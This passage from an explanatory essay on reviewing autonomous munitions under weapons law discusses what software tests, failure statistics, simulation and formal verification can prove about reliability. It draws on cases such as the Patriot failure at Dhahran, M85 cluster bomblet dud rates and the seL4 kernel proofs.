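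If the munition strikes a tractor, a state can legitimately narrow its claim by removing farmland from the set C, because it can also forbid commanders to use the munition over farmland. The ban makes tractors safer, provided that commanders can tell where the farmland is and obey. Popper distrusted narrowing a theory to save it from a counterexample. For instance, a biologist who responds to a black swan by saying that the theory that all swans are white was only ever about European swans has saved the theory by making it cover fewer swans.

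Even with a sound oracle and a valid test, a single failure refutes the claim that the system never errs, but not the claim that it errs rarely enough to be lawful. The failure can still be very useful to engineers, who can examine what went wrong and look for similar scenes.

### When passed tests prove something

Hillel Wayne, a writer on software methods, describes several exceptions to Premise 5 in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. The simplest is a component with few possible inputs. Suppose the munition's arming circuit reads 12 switches, each on or off, and allows the warhead to arm only for certain settings. There are 4,096 settings, and engineers can test them all in an afternoon. If the circuit behaves correctly in every one, and always responds to the same setting in the same way, they have proved that it is correct. A circuit with a memory may not respond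 the same way each time. For example, if its response also depends on how long it has been switched on, that time is a thirteenth input, and the engineers have tested each setting at only one value of it.

Tests can also cover a large or infinite set of cases if engineers can divide it into equivalence classes, which are groups of cases that the system is guaranteed to treat alike. For example, a munition's software might forbid it to strike below an altitude of 300 metres. If engineers can show from the program text that the software uses altitude only in one comparison with 300, they need to test only one altitude below the limit, one above it and the limit itself. The main step of the proof is the reasoning about the program, and the tests complete it.

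Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that tests can demonstrate the absence of errors if the rule for choosing them is valid and reliable. The rule is valid if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one of the test sets it permits would reveal it. The rule is reliable, in a sense unrelated to failure rates, if all the permitted sets give the same verdict. If a program passes one permitted set, reliability means that it would pass all the others too. Since validity means that a program with an error would fail at least one permitted set, the program has no errors.

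The theorem is sound, but showing that a rule has these properties is difficult. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that even tests which execute every statement, or every path, in a program are usually not enough. Bernot (1991) concludes more generally that a set of tests can be evaluated only together with an oracle and some hypotheses about the program, which are needed to infer from passed tests that the program is correct. A reviewer therefore has to judge how well supported those hypotheses are. An engineer can read the code for the altitude rule, but there may be nothing comparable to read for a part of the munition that learned its behaviour from data.

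The software that recognises tanks is an example. People use statistical learning for problems where straightforward rules may be difficult or impossible to design (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Nobody can therefore look up the munition's rule for separating tanks from tractors and work out which images it must treat alike. Engineers can group images by what a person sees in them, such as "tank, side view, light rain". But the software may group them differently, so classifying one image in a group correctly does not guarantee that it will classify another correctly.

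Aviation authorities require tests of life-critical software to show that each condition in the program's decisions affects the outcome. But *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) argues that a neural network, the usual form of image-recognition software, runs more or less the same arithmetic on every picture, so engineers could run all of its code and learn little about how it responds to a rare input.

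### Failures that involve only a few factors

Instead of testing everything or testing at random, testers can cover every combination of a few conditions at a time. This method relies on the fact that software failures usually need only a few conditions to occur together. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, studied how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when someone sets the power to "high" and the timer to 20 minutes, the number is two. They examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. In a study of medical device recalls, 109 recalls had enough detail to judge. Tests of every pair of settings could have detected 97 percent of the flaws in these devices, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In a web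 browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of the failures, and no failure needed more than six.

If no fault needs more than four factors, engineers don't have to test every combination of all 20. They need only a covering array, which is a set of tests in which every combination of any four factors appears at least once. This set is much smaller than the full one because each test covers 4,845 combinations, one for each way to choose four factors from 20. Any four factors with five levels each have 5^4 = 625 combinations, so at least 625 tests are necessary. Kuhn and colleagues suggest allowing two or three times the minimum in practice, or about 1,250 to 1,900 tests. At one test a second, these would take roughly half an hour, while testing every combination of all 20 factors would take three million years.

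This greatly reduces the number of tests needed, and for ordinary software the evidence behind it has grown. *Our Research Program*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, reports that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six variables. But this pattern is empirical, and Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that no one can know in advance how many factors it will take to trigger every fault in a particular system. They also warn that the method may work less well for real-time software and for programs whose behaviour depends on the order of events, and that testers must divide continuous quantities into equivalence classes. All three concerns apply to a munition that tracks moving vehicles.

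Learned perception takes many more runs to test than conventional code. A fault in a conventional program usually appears every time the combination that triggers it occurs, so one test of that combination is enough to expose it. A classifier shown blurred, dark images of tanks will label some correctly and others incorrectly, so testers have to run many images for each combination and record a score. With 5,000 images for each of 1,250 combinations, they would need 6.25 million runs, which is feasible on computers but not on a range with real vehicles.

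Arif and colleagues' work bears on whether small combinations are informative for such systems. They altered inputs in several ways, such as blur and contrast, at several levels of severity, and measured the share of inputs that a classifier still labelled correctly. If the alterations acted independently, the scores would multiply, so a classifier that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate alterations would score 0.504 under all three. Engineers cannot, in general, assume independence. For example, a lane-detection system might cope with fog alone and motion blur alone but fail when both are present, so tests of one factor at a time can mislead.

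Tests of one and two factors were more informative. Arif and colleagues used the results to train a second program, which predicted the scores for combinations of three and four factors. In five classification tasks, four with images and one with text, the method estimated the overall score with an error below 7 percent and needed 60 to 80 percent fewer runs of the classifier. So learned perception does seem to have some of the regularity that Kuhn and colleagues found in ordinary software.

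This result is of limited use in a weapons review because Arif and colleagues predict average scores, whereas a covering array is supposed to expose every fault that involves no more than a set number of factors. If an estimate is wrong by several percent, reviewers can't use it to distinguish a munition that misidentifies one civilian vehicle in a thousand from one that misidentifies one in fifty. The estimates could help engineers find the combinations in which performance is worst and test those more heavily.

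*WM-Cov* counts pairs of categories as well as single ones, on the grounds that driving failures often come from an interaction between the context and how the vehicle behaves. Its score is the share of listed categories and pairs that the tests have covered. A perfect score means that the tests have covered everything on the list, but the list may be incomplete. Some notorious failures needed only one or two factors that testers had left out or varied too little. Kuhn and colleagues cite the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which required only a higher horizontal velocity than the earlier Ariane 4's.

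### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery protecting the air base there did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

Engineers had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected crews to move it often to avoid detection, and to run it for only a few hours in each place. In the Gulf, the Army put Patriots in fixed positions to defend cities and bases against Scuds, which flew at about five times the speed of sound. Nobody had used the system against Scuds before. The battery at Dhahran had been running continuously for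 more than 100 hours.

When a Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer calculated where the object should appear next and searched only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object was there, the computer treated it as a Scud and kept tracking it. The calculation used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, which the computer had to convert to seconds for the calculation. One tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion introduced an error of roughly a ten-millionth of a second for each tick of the clock.

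The error grew for as long as the system stayed on. After one hour the calculated time was off by 0.0034 seconds and the range gate by about 7 metres. The gate was off by 55 metres after eight hours and by 137 metres after 20 hours, when the Scud was outside it and the system could no longer track the missile. After 100 hours the time was off by 0.3433 seconds and the gate by 687 metres.

Two weeks earlier, on 11 February, the Army's Patriot project office in Alabama had received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Israeli crews had collected the data by attaching recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. Officials knew that a Patriot would lose a Scud if the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grew in proportion to time, so they could have calculated that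 this would happen after about 20 hours, but they did not.

Army officials told GAO that they had considered the Israeli experience atypical because they assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software and released a new version on 16 February. On 21 February the project office told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. The office did not specify a length, since officials presumed that no one would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. Crews could have removed the error by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

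According to GAO, the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), citing Army documents, reported that the software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but was not installed at the battery until after the attack. Both may be right if the tape carrying the software took two days to reach Dhahran after arriving in the country.

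The Patriot failure shows how a list of test conditions can go out of date without any change to the weapon, although it was not an unlawful strike and the software contained no machine learning. Running time and target speed together determined the error. A test that combined them at the values the Army was using would have revealed it in less than a day. Those values had seemed irrelevant while the Army expected to fight a mobile war in Europe, but they became normal once it placed the batteries around fixed sites in the desert.

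The Israeli data also bear on premise 4. After eight hours of running, the range gate had not stayed centred on its target, which refuted an assumption the system depended on. Officials changed the software in response, but they treated the conditions behind the finding as unusual and did not ask how long their own batteries had been running. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to find out whether long running times caused other problems.

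## How much confidence a number of passed tests gives

Passed tests can put an upper limit on the likely rate of unlawful strikes, but they cannot rule them out. If the vehicle-hunting munition has ignored civilian vehicles in all 299 trials, a reviewer can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 of them for tanks. Whether the reviewer can rely on that conclusion depends on how engineers chose the trials and what has changed since.

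### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the munition's true failure rate, the chance that it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank in one trial. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 in 100, the chance of 299 passes in a row would be 0.99^299, just under 0.05. A munition with a failure rate of 1 in 100 or higher would therefore pass all 299 trials less than one time in twenty.

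In general, the engineers need enough trials, n, that (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, n is about 3/p. Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many trials.

If the munition fails once, the calculation must include the probability of one failure as well as none, and n rises to about 4.7/p. *M85*, a study of a cluster munition (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), gives the numbers for failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The other two rows come from the same equation.

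| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 | 77,535 |

Engineers should set the number of trials before they start. King and colleagues suggest that testers who see a failure can continue to the larger total required when one failure is allowed, but this lowers the confidence that a pass gives. A munition with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100 has a 5 percent chance of passing 299 trials without a failure, and a further 2.6 percent chance of failing once in those 299 and then passing the next 174. Allowing that one extension therefore reduces confidence from 95 percent to about 92 percent, and each further extension reduces it more.

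A claim made with 95 percent confidence can have much less than a 95 percent chance of being true, although people often treat the two as the same. If every munition that a ministry tested had a failure rate of 1 in 100, about one in twenty would still pass 299 trials. For each of those, the claim that the failure rate was below 1 in 100 would be false.

Reviewers need separate results for each type of person or object that the law protects, which multiplies the number of trials. With six protected categories, a reviewer would need about 4,800 trials without a failure in each, or nearly 29,000 in all, to be 95 percent confident that all six failure rates are below 1 in 1,000.

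### A few dozen live firings

King and colleagues write that live-fire tests large enough to be statistically significant would be too expensive for advanced cluster munitions, such as those whose bomblets carry sensors to find armoured vehicles.

Suppose the budget allows 30 test firings and all 30 succeed. The upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is then 9.5 percent. With 60 successful firings and no failures, the limit falls to just under 5 percent. If one of the 30 fails, it rises to about 15 percent. Trials this small mostly catch gross faults. A munition that fails one time in 50 has a 55 percent chance of passing all 30 firings.

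Engineers can test much of the munition's behaviour more cheaply by mounting its sensor and computer on an aircraft, flying them over parked vehicles all day and recording which ones the software would have struck. This provides many more trials of how well the software recognises vehicles. It doesn't test how the munition behaves in its final dive, when the image changes fast and the airframe shakes, so engineers still need live firings to find faults that appear only then.

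### Failure rates too low to measure

Engineers who build aircraft controls face the same problem when the permitted failure rate is extremely low. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours between failures on average. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

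Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which removing six faults from a program cut its chance of failure per input from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. They assumed the trend would continue and calculated that the program would meet the target once its makers had removed 23 faults. But the later faults appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

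Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testers find the faults that show up often first, so the remaining faults seldom show up and each repair improves the system less.

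These results concern targets that no one has set for a munition. Littlewood and Strigini point out that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because armed forces accept some risk of malfunction in return for better protection from the enemy. But that trade-off benefits the people who use the system, and it seems a poor reason to accept more mistakes against civilians. Strict targets also become relevant when munitions are used in large numbers. If an army uses 5,000 munitions and each flies past 200 civilian vehicles, there are a million chances of a mistaken strike. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 mistaken strikes. Engineers would need three million trials without a failure to rule out a rate of 1 in a million.

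Butler and Finelli allow one exception, a system that has to respond only once a day and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second. About 16 months of testing could show that such a system meets the strictest target. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's defence laboratory, likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A munition might qualify if each encounter with a vehicle counts as one input, since it meets few vehicles in its short life. But Butler and Finelli add that someone also has to check whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than running the test.

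Driverless cars are a more familiar example. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/p rule, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they do no worse, a figure given in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so the same rule requires only about four million miles without an injury.

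### What the calculation assumes

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list discussion in which Strigini defended the RAND study's conclusion and stated its assumptions. The conclusion applies only if the system and the way people use it stay the same, and if miles driven without an accident are the only evidence of safety. The zero-failure rule also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, and it requires the trials to be independent of each other.

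Each kind of situation has to appear about as often in the trials as it will in war. Suppose a munition mistakes 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for tanks in open country and 1 in 50 among farm buildings. If nine-tenths of the trials take place in open country, the engineers will measure an overall error rate of about 3 in 1,000. If the army then uses the munition equally in both settings, the rate will be more than 10 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

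Trials are not independent when they share something that affects the result. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second will record 300 pictures of one tractor in ten seconds, but a reviewer should not count them as 300 trials. Under the standard statistical correction, n trials in clusters of m are worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between trials in the same cluster. If the munition passes each of ten tractors 30 times and the correlation is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 19 independent ones. For the same reason, running one scene on a thousand copies of the software counts as only one trial.

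The system also has to stay unchanged, which is rare for software. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on how much worse the new fault could be. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. Strictly, then, if a munition passes 2,995 trials and receives an update the next day, none of those trials count for the updated version. That is harsh for a small correction to a display, but retraining an image classifier can change how it responds to any picture.

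### The M85 bomblet

The M85 is a small bomb that Israel Military Industries designed to leave fewer duds than older cluster munitions. An artillery shell scatters 49 of them. Each has a fuze that should set it off on impact and a backup that should destroy it a few seconds later if the fuze fails. If both fail, the bomb stays on the ground and can kill whoever disturbs it. The M85 has no autonomy, but states tested it thousands of times before and after its use in war, and clearance teams then counted the duds.

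| Test or strike | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British acceptance tests | 2,940 | 22 | 0.74% |
| British test in Norway, 2005 | 8,575 | 197 | 2.3% |
| Norwegian test, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |
| Three sites in Lebanon, 2006 | at most 392 | 42 | about 11% |

British commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74 percent when their forces fired 102,802 of the bomblets in southern Iraq in 2003, which would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there remembered two to four duds per shell, which implies between 4,000 and 8,000, though nobody kept systematic records. The British figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions* and the others from King and colleagues.

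The acceptance tests recorded 22 failures in 2,940 trials, which gives an upper limit of 1.07 percent at 95 percent confidence, so they did not support the claim that fewer than 1 percent would fail. More importantly, the failure rate in the 2005 test was more than twice that limit. Chance alone therefore does not explain the difference between the two sets of test results, even before either is compared with results from combat.

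Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon during its 2006 war with Hezbollah. King, a former army bomb disposal officer, studied six strike sites in detail with the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian group that clears mines. They counted the empty shells to work out how many bomblets had fallen, and searched for duds on and below the surface. They could calculate a failure rate at three of the sites, and the rates were at least 9.6 percent, 11.5 percent and 12.2 percent. These figures exclude shells that failed to open properly. Including them would have made the rates much higher.

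Three sites are a small sample, and King and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased towards failures, because nobody reported a site where every bomblet had exploded. This bias cannot explain the whole difference. At the Norwegian test rate of 1.11 percent, about 42 percent of shells would leave at least one dud. Those shells would leave 1.3 duds on average, so counting only them would give an apparent failure rate of about 2.6 percent. The eight shells in Lebanon left more than five duds each. Other estimates were somewhat lower. Common Dreams (2007) reported that studies in real conditions had found failure rates of 5 to 10 percent, and a clearance group estimated 1.5 to 3 percent at a fourth site but expected to find more duds there.

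The tests differed from combat in several ways that the engineers could have known about. The Norwegian range was flat, hard gravel, on which impact fuzes work well, so only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets depended on the backup fuze, which failed in nine of them. In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that opened normally had fully armed, which means that both fuzes had failed, compared with fewer than one in ten duds in the Norwegian test. Bomblets from shells fired with a larger propellant charge, which spin faster, also failed more often in the test, at 1.47 percent compared with 0.92 percent. Several armies, including Israel's, have guns that can use a larger charge than any in the test.

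None of this fully accounts for a tenfold difference. The ground at the three Lebanese sites was mostly hard and stony too, and King and colleagues describe conditions there as favourable. They list many possible causes, such as handling errors, age and vegetation, but do not establish how much each contributed. This is more worrying for a reviewer than a single known defect in the tests, because competent engineers with thousands of results could not say afterwards exactly why their estimate was wrong.

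Ynetnews' *IDF to halt use of US cluster bombs* reported that the manufacturer still claimed a dud rate below 1 percent. Israeli defence officials blamed the duds in Lebanon on old American munitions and said they were switching to the M85. According to Katz, in *Safer Israeli cluster bombs not used*, officials said that Israel had not used its self-destructing bomblets in that war. This is hard to reconcile with the M85s that King's team found and photographed there, which the team distinguished from a nearly identical model without a backup fuze. King and colleagues agree, however, that the M85 failed much less often than the American types.

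Britain at first maintained that its M85s were not "dumb" cluster munitions because they had a backup fuze. Cooke (2008) of the Foreign Office told a parliamentary committee that Britain withdrew them in May 2008, along with all its other cluster munitions. The treaty that states adopted that month prohibits the M85. The argument over reliability has since resumed. Lithuania has left the treaty, and Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) rejects claims that any bomblet can achieve a 1 percent failure rate in combat. The group campaigns against these weapons, so its reading is not neutral, but the Norwegian defence ministry's research institute took part in the original study while Norway's army still had M85s in stock.

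With 104 failures in 9,408 trials, the statistical upper limit on the M85's failure rate was 1.3 percent. The rate in Lebanon was about eight times that. Another 10,000 trials on the same gravel would have narrowed the statistical uncertainty but not the gap between the test result and the rate in Lebanon. A review of the vehicle-hunting munition would probably gain more from 500 trials in varied weather, on varied ground and with tired crews than from 5,000 at one range.

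### Learning from use

The public learned how the M85 performed because armies used it. The makers of driverless cars also learn from use, and companies have put driverless taxis into service in several cities. RAND noted in 2016 that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many were on the road. One argument it gave for allowing them early is that they might improve faster and so save more lives overall, though a bad crash could turn the public against them.

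This argument is much weaker for weapons. A taxi company learns of its failures because the car records them, other drivers call the police, and injured people go to hospital. A munition destroys itself and much of the evidence, often in territory its owner does not control, and people who know that it hit a tractor may have no way to tell the army that fired it. Duds remain where they fall, but a mistaken strike may be recorded as a destroyed tank, in which case data from use make the failure rate look lower than it is.

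Miles driven in a city now are good evidence about miles to come, because traffic next month will be much like traffic this month. Past performance is weaker evidence for a weapon, because wars come at irregular intervals and in different places, and the enemy adapts. Article 36 also requires the state to make its determination before it uses the weapon, so a state cannot treat the first thousand strikes as the test.

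As a partial substitute, an army could install the software on a drone whose crew make every decision to strike, record what the software would have done, and compare that with the crew's decisions. This produces trials in real conditions without mistaken strikes by the software. However, the crew's decisions become the standard for judging the software, and they are sometimes wrong. Crews also choose where the drone goes, and may avoid the confusing places where an autonomous munition would later have to work alone.

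### Credit for what reviewers already know

The zero-failure rule uses only test results. Reviewers usually know more, such as how an earlier version performed or how carefully the developers worked. Bayesian methods let them include this knowledge. The reviewer first uses it to assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities based on the test results.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the munition's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and a 10 percent chance that a hidden fault makes it 1 in 50. If the munition passes 30 trials, the probability of the fault falls only from 10 percent to about 6 percent. After 299 passes, it is less than 1 in 2,000. A more sceptical reviewer who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still put the probability of the fault at 36 percent after 30 passes. When live firings are few, the conclusion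 depends heavily on what the reviewer believed before the tests.

A run of passes gives limited confidence even if the reviewer starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. On that assumption, after n passes in n trials, the probability that the next n trials will all succeed is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. After 30 firings without a failure, the probability that the next 30 will all succeed is therefore only about 51 percent.

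Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, accept that claims about dependability will continue to rely partly on expert judgement, and look for a formal way to make them cautious. A little doubt can greatly weaken such a claim. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, but has no idea how often it fails if that is wrong. In the worst case it would then fail every time, so the chance that it fails on its next use could be as high as 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 in 100. To support a lower figure, the expert would have to reduce the 1 percent of doubt or show that the system would still work most of the time if the claim were false. Claiming a lower failure rate with the same 99 percent confidence would hardly change the result.

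Earlier evidence can also mislead if it comes from different conditions. Pooling the British acceptance tests of the M85 with the results from the three Lebanese sites gives 64 failures in 3,332, or 1.9 percent, which would have hidden most of the higher failure rate found in Lebanon. Reviewers can give old evidence less weight, but the right weight depends on how closely the old conditions match the new ones, which is usually what they are trying to find out.

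### Simulation and the search for rare failures

A simulator can test the munition's software on a million scenes in a day. The value of those tests as evidence about the real munition depends on the disagreement rate, d, which is the fraction of scenes where simulation and reality give different results. Whenever the munition fails in a real scene, either it also fails in the simulated version or the two results differ. Its real failure rate is therefore at most its simulated failure rate plus d.

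Engineers can measure d by staging scenes on a range and reproducing each one in the simulator. If 60 live firings all match their simulated versions, the zero-failure rule limits d to about 5 percent. Together with the million simulated passes, this puts the real failure rate below about 1 in 20, but 60 successful live firings alone would have shown the same. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 this way, the engineers would need 2,995 matching pairs, which takes as many live trials as testing without a simulator.

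This reasoning treats the simulator as a black box, but engineers can get better evidence by checking its parts. Comparing thousands of real and simulated infrared images, or measuring the munition's flight in a wind tunnel, costs much less than firing it. The evidence for the whole simulator is then as strong as the engineers' reasons for thinking that parts that are accurate separately remain accurate together.

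Simulators are more useful for finding failures than for counting passes. Suppose dense smoke occurs in 1 scene in 1,000 and the munition errs in a tenth of those scenes. Engineers who choose scenes at random will see one of these errors in about every 10,000 runs, while those who simulate only smoke will see one in about every ten. They can then build the same scene on a range to check that the failure is real. To recover the overall rate of these errors, they multiply the failure rate in smoke by the frequency of smoke (1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000). This method, called importance sampling, can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed.

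But the engineers have to anticipate smoke and know how common it will be. Years of weather records would give them a good estimate for a road, but on a battlefield, an enemy who learns that smoke can make the munition fail will make more of it. If smoke then fills half the scenes, the rate of failures it causes will rise from 1 in 10,000 scenes to 1 in 20.

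## How formal verification works and what has been proved

Testing takes so many trials because each one covers a single input. A formal proof can cover every input at once, as premise 6 states, because engineers reason about the software instead of running it. They have proved detailed properties of an operating system's core and of small neural networks that give advice to aircraft. They can prove much less about networks that recognise objects in camera images, such as the munition's tank classifier.

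### Three ways to cover every input

Let M be the model, X the set of inputs it allows and φ the specification. Verifying the system means proving that M's behaviour satisfies φ for every input in X. The statement to be proved has the same form as the compliance claim, with X in place of the circumstances C and φ in place of the law.

Model checking suits systems with a finite number of states. The tool starts from the initial state, finds every state that could come next, and repeats this for each new state until there are no more. Suppose the munition's controller has three modes (searching, tracking and striking) and a flag that records whether the operator has ordered an abort, which makes six states. Once set, the flag stays set, and the controller may go from tracking to striking only while the flag is clear. The specification requires that the controller never be striking while the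 flag is set.

The tool starts from searching with the flag clear and reaches tracking, then striking. The operator could order an abort during the strike, which leads to striking with the flag set, so the specification fails. The tool prints this sequence as a counterexample. If the engineers change the controller so that an abort during a strike sends it back to searching, the tool finds five reachable states, all of which satisfy the specification. This proves that the specification holds for runs of any length.

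The number of states doubles with each extra yes-or-no variable, so 30 variables give more than a billion states. Verification tools can still handle many practical programs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th competition between automatic verifiers for ordinary software.

Theorem proving can handle infinitely many states. Dijkstra's multiplier had 2^54 possible pairs of inputs, too many to test, but a few lines of algebra can cover them all. Suppose a program multiplies A by B using three whole numbers, which start as a = A, b = B and r = 0. While b is not 0, the program repeatedly checks whether b is odd or even. If b is odd, it adds a to r and subtracts 1 from b. If b is even, it doubles a and halves b.

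The value of a × b + r never changes. After the odd step it is a(b − 1) + (r + a), and after the even step it is 2a × (b/2) + r, both of which equal ab + r. It starts as A × B, so when b reaches 0, r must be A × B. Since b gets smaller at every step, it always reaches 0. The proof assumes that a and r can grow without limit. For a circuit with fixed-width registers, engineers would also have to prove that every value fits in its register.

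For large programs, people write these proofs in a proof assistant, such as Coq or Isabelle. A small core program checks every step and rejects any that does not follow logically.

Reachability analysis follows a set of states through time, which makes it useful for moving vehicles. Suppose the munition is between 0 and 10 metres past a marker and is flying at 20 to 22 metres per second towards a town 150 metres beyond the marker. After t seconds it is between 20t and 10 + 22t metres past the marker. After six seconds this range is 120 to 142 metres, so the munition cannot have reached the town, whatever its exact starting position and speed. It could reach the town after about 6.4 seconds at the earliest, so the engineers would have to show that it has turned away by then.

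When the motion is more complicated, the tool usually cannot calculate the exact set of positions, so it uses a simpler shape that contains the set. If the shape misses the town, so does the munition. If the shape overlaps the town, the munition might still miss it, and the tool has to repeat the calculation with a tighter shape.

### A neural network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of units that each calculate a weighted sum of their inputs and then apply a simple function to it. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Engineers call the unit active in the first case and inactive in the second.

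Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two such units:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

The output is y = h1 + h2, and the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest way to try to prove this is to work out the range of each unit separately. Both sums lie between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is above 1.5, so the result is inconclusive. The bound is too loose because it treats the units as independent. They cannot both be 1, since h1 is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and h2 is 1 only when x2 is 0.

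Splitting the problem by which units are active removes the difficulty, since y is then an ordinary linear formula in each case.

| Active units | Formula for y | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only h1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 |
| Only h2 | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| Both | 2x1 − 1 | 1 |

Every pair of inputs falls under one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1, which proves the specification.

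A verification method is sound if every property it reports as proved holds for the model. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The interval method is sound, since y is never more than 2, but incomplete, since it could not settle whether y can exceed 1.5. Splitting into cases is sound and complete. If the specification had been that y never exceeds 0.9, the engineers would have found a counterexample from the last row, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, where y is 1.

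A complete method may have to check a very large number of cases. Two units give four cases, and each further unit can double the number, so 300 units can give 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every problem of this kind quickly.

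Better bounds can greatly reduce the number of cases. When a unit's sum z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, so h1 is at most (x1 + x2)/2 and h2 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x2 and gives y ≤ x1 + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. This proves the original specification without any splitting.

To prove that y never exceeds 1.2, a tool would have to split the problem into cases, starting with whether h1 is active. If h1 is inactive, the bound on h2 limits y to at most 1, which settles that case. If h1 is active, the bound on y is still 1.5, so the tool splits again on h2, and both new cases give at most 1. The proof takes three cases instead of four. In a large network, this method, called branch and bound, can rule out huge numbers of cases at once.

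### The seL4 kernel and the hacked helicopter

Some of the most detailed proofs concern conventional software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and how they communicate. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a machine-checked proof that seL4's 10,000 lines of C code do only what an abstract specification allows. Researchers then proved that, on a suitably configured system, no program can gain more authority than the access policy gives it, or read or change another program's data without permission. For one family of processors, they extended the correctness and security proofs from the C code to the binary code that the processor runs.

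These theorems rest on assumptions about the hardware and the configuration. They also do not cover timing channels, through which one program can learn another's secrets from how long operations take. Klein and colleagues see the explicitness of a proof's assumptions as an advantage, because engineers then know what else to test.

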